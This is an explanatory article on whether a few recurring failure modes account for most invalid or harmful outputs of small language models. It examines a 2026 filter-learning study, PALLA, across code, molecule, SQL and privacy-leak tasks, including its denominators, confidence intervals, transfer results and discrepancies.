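# Do a few recurring failure modes account for most invalid or harmful outputs of language models?

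## Failure modes, filters and how concentration is measured

Language models sometimes produce invalid or harmful outputs, such as code that does not compile, a formula for a molecule that cannot exist, or a summary that reveals someone's phone number. The concentration of a model's errors is the degree to which these outputs fall into a few recurring kinds. If a handful of kinds cover most of them, a developer can identify and block each kind. But if they are spread over hundreds of rare kinds, blocking the most common few leaves most of the bad outputs, and the developer has to improve the model's behavior more broadly.

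In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026) test the idea directly by deriving small error detectors from the mistakes of five models. They hold that models "often fail in a small number of focused ways". How far that is true depends a good deal on what one counts and which total one divides by.

### Sampling, oracles and bad outputs

A model works with tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. This goes on until the draw produces a special end marker. The probability of a whole output x, made of tokens x₁ to x_T, is therefore a product:

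Pr(x | p) = Pr(x₁ | p) · Pr(x₂ | p, x₁) · … · Pr(x_T | p, x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

where p is the prompt. Because each step is a random draw, the same prompt gives different outputs on different runs. A model makes a given mistake with some frequency, and the way to find the frequency is to draw many outputs and look.

Unconstrained generation samples tokens with no grammar, filter or other rule restricting which outputs can appear. The usual alternative is constrained decoding, which uses a grammar, a formal description of the permitted strings. Before drawing each token, the software gives zero probability to every token that cannot lead to a permitted string. This helps, but grammars cannot express everything that makes an output acceptable. Kim and colleagues give the example of type safety, which roughly means that a program never uses one sort of data where it needs another. A model constrained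 by a grammar can therefore still write programs that fail to compile.

"Unconstrained" describes only how a model's tokens are drawn, not how the model was trained. The five models in the 2026 study were all instruction-tuned, and even a model with extensive safety training generates unconstrained output if nothing screens its tokens as they are generated.

An oracle is an outside check that decides which outputs are bad. Formally, it is a function that returns true or false for any string, and the bad outputs are those for which it returns false. For programs in TypeScript, a typed relative of JavaScript, the compiler can serve as the oracle. For molecules, a chemistry toolkit can check whether the structure is chemically possible. For summaries of conversations with a personnel department, Kim and colleagues wrote a leak detector that takes the employee's name, phone number, e-mail address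 and similar details from the annotated dialogue and rejects any summary that contains one of them.

An oracle detects only the errors it checks for. The TypeScript compiler can accept a program that solves the wrong problem, and a leak detector that looks for exact values will pass a summary that makes the employee recognisable by description. Any error count therefore depends on the oracle, and a stricter oracle could find both more errors and a different mix of them.

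An invalid output is one that the oracle for its task rejects. It may be harmless, like a program with a missing bracket. A harmful output is one that breaks a safety or privacy rule, even if it is well formed, like fluent, correct instructions for a crime. An output can be both when the oracle itself tests for a safety or privacy rule, as the leak detector does. "Bad output" here means either kind. The distinction matters for measurement because compilers need few resources and give consistent results, whereas many harms can be judged only by a person or another model, whose mistakes then enter the count.

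Concentration also depends on the prompts. If Pr(p) is how often each prompt p occurs in the sample, the chance of seeing output o is the sum over all prompts of Pr(p) · Pr(o | p). Changing the mix of prompts therefore changes the mix of errors, even when the model stays the same. So a figure for concentration applies only to a particular combination of model, set of prompts and oracle.

### Failure modes and filters

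A failure mode is a group of bad outputs that share a recognisable cause or pattern. In one example from the 2026 study, Qwen2.5-7B often uses a nonexistent operator, torch.aten.softmax, when it writes functions in MLIR, a language that compilers use internally. All the programs that fail for this reason form one failure mode.

A filter is a test that flags outputs showing one failure mode. For the softmax mistake, searching for the nonexistent operator's name is nearly enough. A prefix filter checks an output while the model is still writing it and can stop it early. This works well for the softmax mistake because nothing the model writes after the operator can make the program compile.

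Filters and failure modes do not match one to one. A filter can miss some instances of the failure it targets. For example, one filter might match phrases like "called John" and another phrases like "approved by John", although both catch the same failure, a summary that reveals a name. The top three filters could all target a single failure mode, in which case they would understate how concentrated the errors are by mode. Conversely, a loosely written filter can catch several unrelated mistakes.

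A filter's catch share is the percentage of a sample's bad outputs that it flags. A filter that flags everything has a catch share of 100%, so the measure is useful only alongside a check that the filter doesn't flag good outputs.

### The top-k share and its three denominators

Let B be the set of bad outputs in a sample, and let Fᵢ be the bad outputs that filter i flags. The catch share of filter i is |Fᵢ| / |B|, where the bars stand for the number of outputs in a set. Now rank the filters from most to least active. The top-k share is

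|F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ F_k| / |B|

The symbol ∪ means the union of the sets, which counts each output once, even if several filters flag it. With k = 3, the formula gives the top-three share.

The union matters because filters can catch the same outputs. Suppose a sample has 100 bad outputs. Filter A catches 40 and filter B catches 30, 15 of which A also catches. Filter C catches another 20 and filter D another 5, with no overlap. Adding the catch shares of A, B and C gives 90%, but this counts 15 outputs twice. Their union contains 40 + 15 + 20 = 75 outputs, so the top-three share is 75%.

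The top-k share measures how much the k most active filters catch together, but a different set of k filters can catch more. In the same example, the two most active filters, A and B, together catch 55 outputs, while A and C together catch 60.

Two other percentages look similar to the top-three share. The first is the top three filters' share of the bad outputs that at least one filter catches. All four filters together catch 80 bad outputs, and the top three catch 75 of them, or 94%. The second is the top three's share of trigger events, which count every firing of every filter. A, B, C and D fire 40 + 30 + 20 + 5 = 95 times, and the top three account for 90 of those firings, or 95%.

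Both of these percentages leave out the bad outputs that no filter catches. To see how much that can hide, add 100 more bad outputs to the sample, all of kinds that none of the four filters recognises:

| Denominator | Original sample | Top-three result | With 100 more uncaught outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bad outputs | 75 of 100 | 75% | 37.5% |
| Bad outputs that any filter catches | 75 of 80 | 94% | 94% |
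| Trigger events | 90 of 95 | 95% | 95% |

The model's errors are now far more scattered, but only the first row shows this. The second row measures how catches are divided among the filters, so it can reach 90% even when the filters together catch almost nothing.

When a system discards a draft as soon as a filter fires and then tries again, trigger events accumulate over the retries, so a single prompt on which the model keeps repeating one mistake can add dozens. The events also come from filtered generation, where the mix of errors may differ from that of the unconstrained model.

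These figures are easy to mix up. Kim and colleagues use all three denominators. For the filter that catches the softmax mistake and two similar operators, they report 35.0% of errors in the main text, 35.0% of trigger events in the appendix, and 33.2% of trigger events in a panel of the same appendix. The gap is small here but could be larger in other cases, so a reader who sees a high percentage for "the top three filters" should check the denominator before drawing conclusions.

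Sample size also limits precision. If a few failure modes account for 50% of bad outputs, an estimate from a random sample of 400 bad outputs will be within about 5 percentage points of the true share 95% of the time. With a sample of 25, the margin is about 20 points. Good models produce few errors to study, so their shares are harder to estimate precisely.

### Where the expectation comes from

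Long before language models, software engineers expected errors to concentrate. They call this the Pareto principle or the 80–20 rule, the idea that a fifth of the parts causes four fifths of the trouble. Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, tested it on two releases of a commercial system. According to Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, the releases had 140 and 246 modules (self-contained units of code), and in both, 20% of the modules held about 60% of the faults that testers found before release. Faults found after release were even more concentrated, with 10% of the modules holding all of them in one release and 80% in the other. When Galinac Grbac and colleagues repeated the analysis on five releases of a telephone-exchange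 product, the worst 20% of modules held 63% to 80% of the pre-release faults, but the worst 10% held only 39% to 62% of the post-release faults. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, put the usual share of defects in the worst 20% of modules at 60% to 90%, with a median of about 80%. Adams, in a 1984 study of IBM products, measured how often each fault caused trouble in use. As Fenton and Neil (1999) summarise his finding in *Software metrics*, a small proportion of the latent faults caused most operational failures. His data are unusual in recording how much customers used the software, which Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, attributes to IBM charging by machine use. Boehm and Basili also cite an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the defects accounted for about 90% of the downtime.

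These results make concentration a reasonable guess for language models, though a weaker one than the round numbers make it seem. Most of the counts are by location in the code, while a failure mode is a pattern, so a mistake that one programmer repeated across fifty modules would look scattered. A fifth of the modules is also more than "a few", since it comes to 28 in Fenton and Ohlsson's first release. Adams's comparison is the closer parallel, because a fault that causes many separate failures in use resembles a failure mode that produces many bad outputs.

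The software studies also differ on whether the modules with the most faults before release have the most afterwards. In Fenton and Ohlsson's system, according to Fenton and Neil, almost all the faults found in testing were in modules that later had almost no faults in operation. Fenton and Neil suspect that testing was uneven, so that faults in the less tested modules surfaced only in operation. Galinac Grbac and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with positive correlations of 0.27 to 0.88 between pre-release and post-release faults, although their post-release data covered only tests at the customer's site, not normal operation. Similarly, a language model's most common failures on a set of test prompts may not be its most common failures in use.

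Software engineers could check whether the modules with the most faults were simply the largest. In the first release Fenton and Ohlsson studied, the 20% of modules with 60% of the faults made up only 30% of the code. Failure modes have no equivalent of lines of code, and their number depends on how finely someone divides them. Splitting one mode into five changes what counts as 20% of the modes, so a rule like "20% of the modes cause 80% of the errors" has no fixed meaning. Fixing the number of filters at three avoids that problem, though how broad each filter is still matters.

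From here on, "most" means more than half of all bad outputs. Errors can cluster without meeting that threshold. Suppose a model had 20 equally common failure modes that didn't overlap, with one filter for each. The top three filters would catch 15% of its bad outputs. If they caught 40% instead, that would be good evidence that the errors cluster, but blocking those three modes would still remove fewer than half of the original bad outputs.

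## How filters are learned from a model's own mistakes

Measuring a top-three share requires a set of filters, and the result depends on how good those filters are. Kim and colleagues produce theirs with an algorithm called PALLA, which collects a sample of a model's mistakes and uses a second model to write short Python functions that detect the recurring ones. Nobody has to list the likely errors in advance. The researchers say they are unfamiliar with molecular chemistry, for example, but PALLA still gave them filters for molecules.

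### The PALLA algorithm

For Qwen2.5-7B writing functions in MLIR, the compiler language from the softmax example, the steps are:

1. Draw 50 functions from the model by unconstrained generation.
2. Run the oracle on each one. Here the oracle is the MLIR compiler, which gives an error message for each function it rejects.
3. Group the rejected functions by error message. One group contains functions with undefined operators, another contains functions that give an operator the wrong number of inputs, and so on.
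4. Send each group to GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, along with the accepted functions for contrast, and prompt it to write candidate filters.
5. Test each candidate. It has to catch functions from its own group and leave good functions alone. If it fails, send it back to GPT-5.4-mini with the reason, up to a fixed number of times, and discard it if it still fails.

The filters that pass form the final set, and any one of them can stop an output.

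Grouping makes the fourth step easier because outputs that fail for the same reason tend to look alike, so a simple filter can cover many of them. If an oracle doesn't report why outputs are invalid, PALLA puts them all in one group. When an MLIR or TypeScript program contains several errors, Kim and colleagues use only the first one the compiler reports, so a mistake that usually comes after another is hard to see at this stage. A summary that leaks both a name and a phone number, however, goes into both groups.

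The softmax filter came from the undefined-operator group for Qwen2.5-7B. The task uses MLIR's torch dialect. According to Xilinx's *‘torch’ Dialect*, this part of the language connects MLIR to PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The filter looks for a line that assigns the result of torch.aten.softmax, torch.aten.log_softmax or torch.aten.logsumexp to a variable. The compiler recognises none of these names, but they are plausible guesses. Softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities, is a standard operation in neural networks, and PyTorch's own list of operators includes aten._log_softmax, with an extra underscore.

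The filter matches torch.aten.softmax only if a space or line break follows, so it would ignore a valid operator whose longer name started the same way. Some real operators have names with an added ending, such as torch.aten.transpose.int in a sample program from *nelli* (2023).

Kim and colleagues run the procedure three times for each model and task. The first round learns from unconstrained outputs. For the second, they draw a new sample of the same size with the first filters switched on, and for the third they do this again with the filters from both earlier rounds. They repeat the process because blocking a model's usual mistakes changes which mistakes it makes. When Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote TypeScript without filters, 260 of 500 answers failed with the error code TS1005, a syntax error. With the first-round filters on, only 7 did. Meanwhile, failures with the code TS2304, which means that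 the program uses a name the compiler can't find, rose from 23 to 51. That gave GPT-5.4-mini enough examples to write an effective filter for them. (The study's summary of its most active filters seems to list this one under a different round and error code, so the exact history is unclear.)

The most active filters came mostly from the first round, which suggests that a model's most common failures usually appear in the first sample. Later rounds add filters for rarer failures. For MLIR, the five models had an average of 27 filters each, from 20 for Qwen2.5-7B to 32 for Qwen2.5-14B. For TypeScript, Qwen2.5-1.5B had 132. That is a lot if the model fails in only a few focused ways, although many of these filters could be catching the same outputs or very few outputs.

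### Sound filters and distributionally sound filters

When a filter fires, the sampling software drops the draft, sets the probability of that prefix to zero and tries again, using a method from Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*. The model can then no longer produce any output that begins with that prefix, including a good one. A sound filter never stops a prefix that could still end well. Formally, a filter is sound for an oracle O if, for every prefix s on which it fires and every possible continuation s′,

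O(s · s′) = false

where s · s′ is the text of s followed by s′. The softmax filter meets this condition.

Kim and colleagues only require each filter to cover a mistake that the model actually makes. A filter doesn't have to be complete, which would mean firing on every prefix that is certain to lead to a bad output.

They would like filters to be sound but do not insist on it. Showing that a prefix has no valid continuation is often an undecidable problem, which means that no algorithm can settle every case, and a filter that was always right could be very complicated. They settle for distributional soundness, which lets a filter stop good outputs if this particular model almost never writes them. Let Pr(o) be the chance that the model produces output o, given the mix of prompts. A filter is distributionally sound within ε if

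Σ Pr(o) < ε

where the sum covers all the good outputs that the filter would stop. The study sets ε at 1%.

One of the TypeScript filters for Qwen2.5-1.5B rejects any answer that starts with white space, meaning spaces or line breaks. The filter is not sound, because TypeScript allows white space before code and many correct programs begin that way. But in the learning sample, every Qwen2.5-1.5B answer that started with white space was invalid, often because the model had left the body of the function empty, so the filter rejects almost no valid answers from this model.

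Gemma3-12B often puts line breaks before a correct answer, so the same filter stops most of its output, both valid and invalid. The filter also flags all of Gemma's invalid TypeScript answers, but this 100% catch share gives no information about Gemma's errors. Distributional soundness therefore depends on both the filter and the model, and a developer who replaces the model has to test the filters again.

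It can also fail for the original model. Once some filters are on, the model writes things it rarely wrote before, and some of them are good. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues apply the 1% limit twice, first to the model's own valid outputs and then to an external set of valid outputs. For TypeScript, the external set contains 390 solutions, so a filter that fires on four of them exceeds the limit.

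The check on the model's own outputs can be weak. Only 27.5% of Qwen2.5-14B's unconstrained MLIR functions compiled in the test, so a learning sample of 50 would probably contain about 14 valid functions. A filter that stopped a fifth of the model's good outputs would have about a 4% chance of stopping none of those 14. The risk is small for one filter, but PALLA tests dozens of candidates, so the external set has to catch many of the bad ones.

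The 1% limit also applies to each filter separately, so 30 filters could together remove 30% of the model's outputs, all of them good, if each stopped a different 1%. Kim and colleagues found no sign of losses on that scale in the qualities they measured. For instance, the filtered summaries contained about as many of the permitted details as the unfiltered ones.

### Models, tasks and samples

The study covers five open models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B. The models are small enough that each experiment ran on a single graphics processor. The main text reports four tasks, and an appendix adds a fifth, writing database queries in SQL. Each of the 25 combinations of model and task has its own filters.

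| Task | Oracle | Error groups | Learning sample, per round | Test sample | External valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR functions | MLIR compiler | 8 | 50 | 200 | A fixed set of programs |
| Molecules | RDKit, a chemistry toolkit, and a drug-likeness score | 8 for impossible molecules, 1 for low scores | 100 | 200 | 1,000 molecules |
| Summaries of personnel dialogues | Leak detector | 5, one per kind of private detail | 500 (5 for each of 100 dialogues) | 500 (10 for each of 50 other dialogues) | 388 summaries without leaks |
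| TypeScript functions | TypeScript compiler | One per error code | 500 (5 for each of 100 problems) | 500 (10 for each of 50 other problems) | 390 solutions |
| SQL queries | PostgreSQL, a database system | 7 | 130 (5 for each of 26 questions) | 400 (10 for each of 40 other questions) | 400 queries |

For summaries, TypeScript and SQL, the test prompts differ from the learning prompts, so a filter has to catch mistakes that recur across prompts. In the MLIR and molecule tasks, any valid function or good molecule is acceptable. Those tests are easier because they only show that a model repeats its mistakes on the same kind of request. More varied requests might have produced more varied errors.

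In the molecule task, the oracle rejects impossible molecules and also uses QED, a score from 0 to 1 for how suitable a molecule looks as a drug. Kim and colleagues treat the higher-scoring molecules in each model's range as good and the lower-scoring ones as bad. So even a model whose molecules are all chemically possible has "bad" outputs, and a score that counts as bad for one model may count as good for another. This affects the results considerably, because most of the frequently triggered molecule filters target low scores. One of them, learned for Qwen2.5-14B, rejects any molecule with three or more carbonyl groups (a carbon atom joined to an oxygen atom by a double bond). Such molecules can exist, but the ones this model generates tend to score badly.

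The TypeScript test has a smaller weakness. Its problems come from a benchmark of 390, and the external set has 390 solutions, so the set presumably includes solutions to the 50 test problems. If so, PALLA discarded some filters because they blocked solutions to those problems. This doesn't inflate the number of bad outputs that the filters catch, but it could make them seem less likely to block good outputs than they would be on new problems.

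### Failures that prefix filters cannot express

A prefix filter can only catch a failure that is recognisable from the text written so far. Kim and colleagues give an example from SQL queries for a 13-table database of Formula 1 racing results. Llama3.1-8B often refers to results.status, a column that does not exist, and GPT-5.4-mini proposed a filter for this error. But the database does have a column named results.statusId, and the model has to write results.status before it can finish that name. The filter would therefore stop valid queries as well as invalid ones, so PALLA rejected it. PALLA rejected other candidates for the same reason and ended up with no filters for Llama3.1-8B's most important SQL errors.

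A prefix filter could, it seems, soundly capture this failure, although the paper presents it as one that such filters can't. The filter could wait one more character after results.status and fire only if that character is a space, comma or other punctuation mark, much as the softmax filter waits for a space. This would take slightly more computation, because the model would write a little more before the filter stopped it. The filter may therefore be missing more because of what GPT-5.4-mini proposed within its allowed retries than because of a general limit of prefix filters.

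Other failures, especially omissions, are harder to express as filters. Chemists' text notation for molecules marks where a ring of atoms opens and where it closes, and one of the errors that RDKit reports is a ring that never closes. The model could still close the ring at any point before the output ends, so a sound filter can't flag the error until the output is finished.

The filters also receive only the model's output, not the prompt. One of the summary filters looks for "named", "called", "identified as" or "referred to as", followed by a capitalised word. It isn't given the employee's name, so it would also block a harmless phrase like "a course called Leadership". The filter still works because these models mostly use such phrases to introduce people, but this approach would not work for a failure that depends on what the user requested. *AutoHarness* (Murphy, 2026) reports a related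 method that can handle context. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, wrote code to block its own illegal moves in games and improved it over a few rounds of feedback. The code prevented every illegal move in 145 games, which required it to take the position into account, since a move's legality usually depends on the position.

PALLA also needs enough failures to learn from. Gemma3-12B's TypeScript compiled 95% of the time, which left only 25 invalid answers, and the few filters learned from them rarely triggered. For SQL, Qwen2.5-7B produced 48 invalid queries, or about seven for each of the seven error groups, which was too few to learn filters that worked on new queries.

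In all these cases, the filters can miss errors that are concentrated in a few types. Llama3.1-8B's SQL errors are the clearest example, since the model often repeats one mistake that no filter catches. A low share of caught errors can therefore mean either that a model's errors are scattered or that PALLA failed to write filters for the common ones.

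## How much the top three filters catch

Kim and colleagues applied each model's filters to the bad outputs in its unfiltered test sample. They calculated the share of these outputs caught by all the filters together and the share caught by the three most active. The table gives both shares as percentages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Task and filters | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma3-12B |
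|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR, all | 74.7 (68.1–80.8) | 74.2 (67.4–80.3) | 84.8 (78.6–90.3) | 49.2 (40.9–57.6) | 64.2 (57.2–71.1) |
| MLIR, top three | 33.5 (26.9–40.7) | 51.7 (44.4–59.0) | 40.0 (32.4–48.3) | 22.0 (15.2–28.8) | 27.3 (21.4–33.7) |
| Molecules, all | 44.9 (37.7–52.7) | 58.1 (48.4–67.7) | 46.5 (36.0–57.0) | 59.6 (52.4–66.9) | 74.3 (66.1–82.6) |
| Molecules, top three | 16.8 (11.4–22.8) | 35.5 (25.8–45.2) | 38.4 (27.9–48.8) | 48.2 (40.4–56.0) | 62.4 (53.2–71.6) |
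| Summaries, all | 95.3 (90.6–99.1) | 92.7 (87.8–96.7) | 82.7 (71.2–92.3) | 90.8 (83.1–96.9) | 55.6 (22.2–88.9) |
| Summaries, top three | 75.5 (67.0–83.0) | 48.8 (39.8–57.7) | 42.3 (28.8–55.8) | 32.3 (21.5–43.1) | 33.3 (0.0–66.7) |
| TypeScript, all | 99.3 (98.3–100.0) | 71.3 (63.5–79.1) | 74.4 (59.0–87.2) | 94.1 (91.2–96.7) | 4.0 (0.0–12.0) |
| TypeScript, top three | 75.2 (71.0–79.3) | 16.5 (9.6–23.5) | 35.9 (20.5–51.3) | 57.5 (51.6–63.4) | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) |
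| SQL, all | 75.3 (70.2–79.9) | 27.0 (20.3–34.5) | 46.2 (34.6–56.4) | 8.7 (5.0–12.8) | 24.1 (16.1–33.3) |
| SQL, top three | 32.1 (27.1–37.5) | 24.3 (17.6–31.1) | 41.0 (30.8–52.6) | 5.0 (2.3–8.3) | 24.1 (14.9–33.3) |

The researchers give no overall tally, but one can be calculated from their table. The top-three share runs from 0% to 75.5%. It averages about 40% over the 20 pairs of model and task in the main text, and 37% over all 25 pairs when SQL is included. It exceeds half in only 5 of the 25: Qwen2.5-1.5B on summaries and TypeScript, Llama3.1-8B on TypeScript, Gemma3-12B on molecules, and Qwen2.5-7B on MLIR. The share for all the filters together exceeds half in 17.

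Sampling error leaves some of these results in doubt. For Qwen2.5-7B on MLIR, the interval runs from 44.4% to 59.0%, so the true share could be above or below 50%. The intervals for the other four majorities are entirely above 50%. In 14 pairs the whole interval is below 50%, and in the remaining 6 the estimate is below 50% but the interval includes 50%.

The intervals for summaries, TypeScript and SQL are probably too narrow. Their widths match those of intervals that treat every bad output as an independent draw. But each of the 40 or 50 prompts was used for ten outputs, and a model that makes a mistake once on a prompt is likely to repeat it. A new set of prompts could therefore change the shares by more than the intervals suggest.

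The averages also give every pair equal weight, so 9 leaking summaries from Gemma3-12B count as much as 420 invalid TypeScript answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B (both counts are derived from the percentages). Pooling the bad outputs instead gives a top-three share of about 46% for the four main tasks and 41% when SQL is included. For TypeScript alone, the pooled share is 58%, because the two models that fail most often also have the highest top-three shares.

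### Clustered errors, but seldom a majority

Kim and colleagues conclude that the results confirm their "cluster hypothesis", because the top three filters catch a significant portion of the errors. They set no threshold in advance, so it is unclear what result would have counted against the hypothesis.

The errors clearly cluster when compared with one possible baseline, in which all filters are equally active. Each model has about 27 MLIR filters, so under that baseline any three would account for about 11% of trigger events. The actual top three accounted for 48.6% on average, and the top five for 64.2%. For molecules, the figures were 63.9% and 78.0%.

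Equal activity is a weak baseline, though. Word frequencies, city sizes and many other counts follow a pattern in which the second most common item is about half as common as the first, the third about a third as common, and so on. If 27 filters followed this pattern, the top three would account for 47% of triggers and the top five for 59%, which is close to the MLIR result. In such a distribution, a few items are clearly the most common, but the many less common ones together still make up about half of the total.

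The size of the leading cluster also varies between models. Qwen2.5-7B's softmax filter fired 130 times while the software collected 200 functions, and it caught 35.0% of the model's bad functions. No single mistake dominates for Llama3.1-8B, whose most active MLIR filter fired 14 times (13.3% of the model's triggers) and the next one 12 times (11.4%).

The main text leads with the most favourable MLIR case, Qwen2.5-7B, for which the top three of 20 filters catch 70% of the errors that the full set catches, or 51.7% of all errors. For the other four models, the top three catch between 42% and 48% of the errors caught by the full set. Across the whole table, the top three account for more than half of the caught errors in 15 of the 25 pairs, and for more than half of all errors in 5. Gemma3-12B's top three SQL filters catch everything that the full set catches, but this is only 24.1% of the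 model's invalid queries.

Trigger counts can be even more misleading about how common a mistake is in unfiltered answers. Qwen2.5-14B's most active TypeScript filter, which looks for programs that assign a new value to a constant, fired 645 times while the software collected 500 answers. Yet only 39 of the model's 500 unfiltered answers were invalid, and the top three filters together caught 14 of them. Either the model repeated the same mistake many times on a few problems, or the filter also stopped drafts that would have compiled.

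For molecules, the result depends partly on what counts as bad. More than 83.5% of Gemma3-12B's molecules were chemically possible, so at most 33 of 200 were impossible. But 109 counted as bad, so most of these were possible molecules with low drug-likeness scores. Gemma3-12B's 62.4% top-three share for molecules therefore mostly reflects the kinds of low-scoring molecules it tends to generate, rather than its mistakes in chemistry.

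### Why the top three may not be the best three

The "top three" are the filters that stopped the most drafts during filtered generation. Kim and colleagues then measured how many of the bad outputs produced without filters these three catch. A high-ranking filter may catch few of them if its target mistake became common only after other filters had blocked the model's usual ones, or if the model kept repeating that mistake on a single prompt.

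The two rankings differ for Gemma3-12B on TypeScript. All of its filters together catch 1 of the 25 invalid answers, and the top three catch none. A less active filter must catch that one answer, so the top three are not the three that catch the most invalid answers. The same may be true on a larger scale for Qwen2.5-7B, whose top three TypeScript filters catch 16.5% of invalid answers while the full set catches 71.3%. Alternatively, its errors could be spread over many filters.

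The reported shares can therefore understate concentration. The best combination of three filters must catch at least as much as the top three and no more than the full set, so the number of pairs in which three of these filters could catch a majority is between 5 and 17. Narrowing that range would require each filter's catch share on the unfiltered outputs and the overlaps between filters.

The upper end of the range is slightly uncertain because some of the paper's figures disagree. The largest gap is for Qwen2.5-14B on TypeScript, where all the filters together catch 74.4% of the invalid answers (29 of 39) in the main results but 43.6% (17 of 39) in an appendix table. The study's TypeScript average of 68.6% is consistent only with the higher figure, though this doesn't establish which one is correct. With the lower figure, all the filters together would catch more than half of the invalid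 answers in 16 pairs instead of 17.

Other discrepancies are smaller or affect only trigger counts. For Llama3.1-8B on SQL, the full catch share is 8.7% in one place and 7.3% in another, and several molecule figures differ by a few points. The appendix reports over 1,000 triggers each for the most active TypeScript filters for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama3.1-8B, while the main text lists 645 as the highest count for the task. None of these differences changes the count of 5 pairs.

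### Name leaks in the summaries

The summary task is the clearest sign that three filters can miss a strong concentration of failures. A name was the only private detail in 63.2% of the leaking summaries from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in more than 75% of those from every other model.

If "revealing a name" counts as a single failure mode, it accounts for most of the leaks in all five models. But the top three filters catch more than half of the leaks only for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For Llama3.1-8B they catch 32.3%, although the full set catches 90.8%.

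The gap arises because each filter recognises particular phrases. Qwen2.5-1.5B's most active filter covers both direct statements of a name, such as "their name is John", and actions attributed to someone, such as "approved by John". It fired 179 times. Llama3.1-8B's most active filter covers only attributed actions and fired 68 times. The top-three share for this task therefore depends a lot on how GPT-5.4-mini, the model that wrote the filters, divided the phrases among them. A single check given the employee's name could catch all of these leaks.

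The dialogues may partly explain why names dominate the leaks. A summary of someone's request to a personnel department naturally starts with who made it and seldom needs to repeat their phone number. Leak rates for each kind of detail, relative to how often the dialogues contain it, would be needed to tell whether the models are worse at withholding names or just have more occasion to use them. The evidence for Gemma3-12B is also very thin, since only 9 of its 500 summaries leaked anything.

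### Using one model's filters on another

If models share failure modes, a developer could use one set of filters for every model. To test this, Kim and colleagues applied each model's filters to the bad outputs of the other four. The table shows the average share of bad outputs that a model's filters caught for that model and for the others, and the ratio between the two averages with its 95% interval.

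| Task | Own outputs | Other models' outputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR | 69.4% | 24.4% | 0.35 (0.32–0.38) |
| Molecules | 56.7% | 13.9% | 0.24 (0.22–0.27) |
| Summaries | 83.4% | 68.1% | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| TypeScript | 68.6% | 65.3% | 0.95 (0.90–1.01) |
| SQL | 36.3% | 22.8% | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) |

Filters for summaries transfer well between models because all five mostly leak names, and in similar phrases. MLIR filters transfer badly, even within the Qwen2.5 family. The filters from the 14B model catch 84.8% of its own bad functions but only 23.1% of the 1.5B model's and 11.8% of the 7B model's.

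One model's filters can still work well on another if the two share a leading mistake. Llama3.1-8B's MLIR filters catch 45.5% of Qwen2.5-14B's bad functions, compared with 49.2% of Llama's own. One of these filters detects operators with the wrong number of inputs, Qwen2.5-14B's most common error.

How well filters transfer between models also depends on how broad they are. Qwen2.5-14B's molecule filters catch 38.5% of Llama3.1-8B's bad molecules, largely through the short rule that rejects any molecule with three carbonyl groups. Llama3.1-8B's own top filters target similar molecules, but their rules are narrower and miss most of Qwen2.5-14B's bad molecules. A low transfer rate can therefore mean that two models fail differently or that the filters describe the same failure too narrowly.

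The TypeScript ratio of 0.95 is inflated, partly because some filters reject other models' good answers along with the bad ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B's white-space filter does this to Gemma3-12B's answers. Without it, Qwen2.5-1.5B's filters catch 56.0% of Gemma3-12B's invalid answers instead of 100%.

Gemma also inflates the ratio. Its own filters catch only 4% of its invalid TypeScript, which lowers the average for models' own outputs and makes transfer look better by comparison. The appendix's figures for individual pairs of models give a ratio of about 0.98, and leaving Gemma out reduces it to about 0.85. Kim and colleagues plausibly attribute this still high ratio to the models sharing filters for missing punctuation, functions that fail to return a value, and values of the wrong type, which together make up most of the models' TypeScript errors. But the calculation uses only bad outputs, so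 it can't measure how many good answers the filters from another model would stop.

The SQL ratio, 0.63, is nearly twice the MLIR ratio, but only because the SQL filters don't catch many of their own model's errors. They catch a slightly smaller share of other models' errors than the MLIR filters do.

### Models that make few mistakes

PALLA learns from failures, so competent models give it little to work with. The TypeScript results show the difficulty:

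| Model | Invalid answers out of 500 | Top-three share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 420 | 75.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 273 | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 115 | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39 | 35.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 25 | 0.0% |

The two models with the most errors have much higher top-three shares than the other three models. Weak models may repeat the same errors more often. But PALLA also had far more examples from these models, so it could write better filters for them. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. The pattern doesn't hold for MLIR, where Gemma3-12B has the most bad functions but the second-lowest top-three share.

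Gemma3-12B has a top-three share of zero on TypeScript, but filters from Qwen2.5-7B catch 11 of its 25 invalid answers and filters from Llama3.1-8B catch 12. Unless those filters also block Gemma's valid answers, many of its errors follow patterns that PALLA found in other models but had too few examples to learn from Gemma.

A larger sample would help. Gemma fails 5% of the time, so collecting 420 invalid answers would take about 8,400 attempts, compared with the 500 per round the researchers used. They acknowledge this option and the extra resources it would require.

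### From small open models to frontier models

The largest of the five models has 14 billion parameters and is far weaker than frontier models, the most capable ones available. Applying the study's results to frontier models assumes that the failures of small models persist as models improve. Research on other tasks supports this assumption for broad types of failure but much less for specific mistakes.

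*CritICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the mistakes that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes made on mathematics problems. A language model sorted the mistakes into categories, and the researchers ranked the categories by frequency for each model. The 72B model's ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with the 1.5B model's and 0.84 with the 7B model's, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlations between the Qwen and Llama families were lower, at 0.43 and 0.46.

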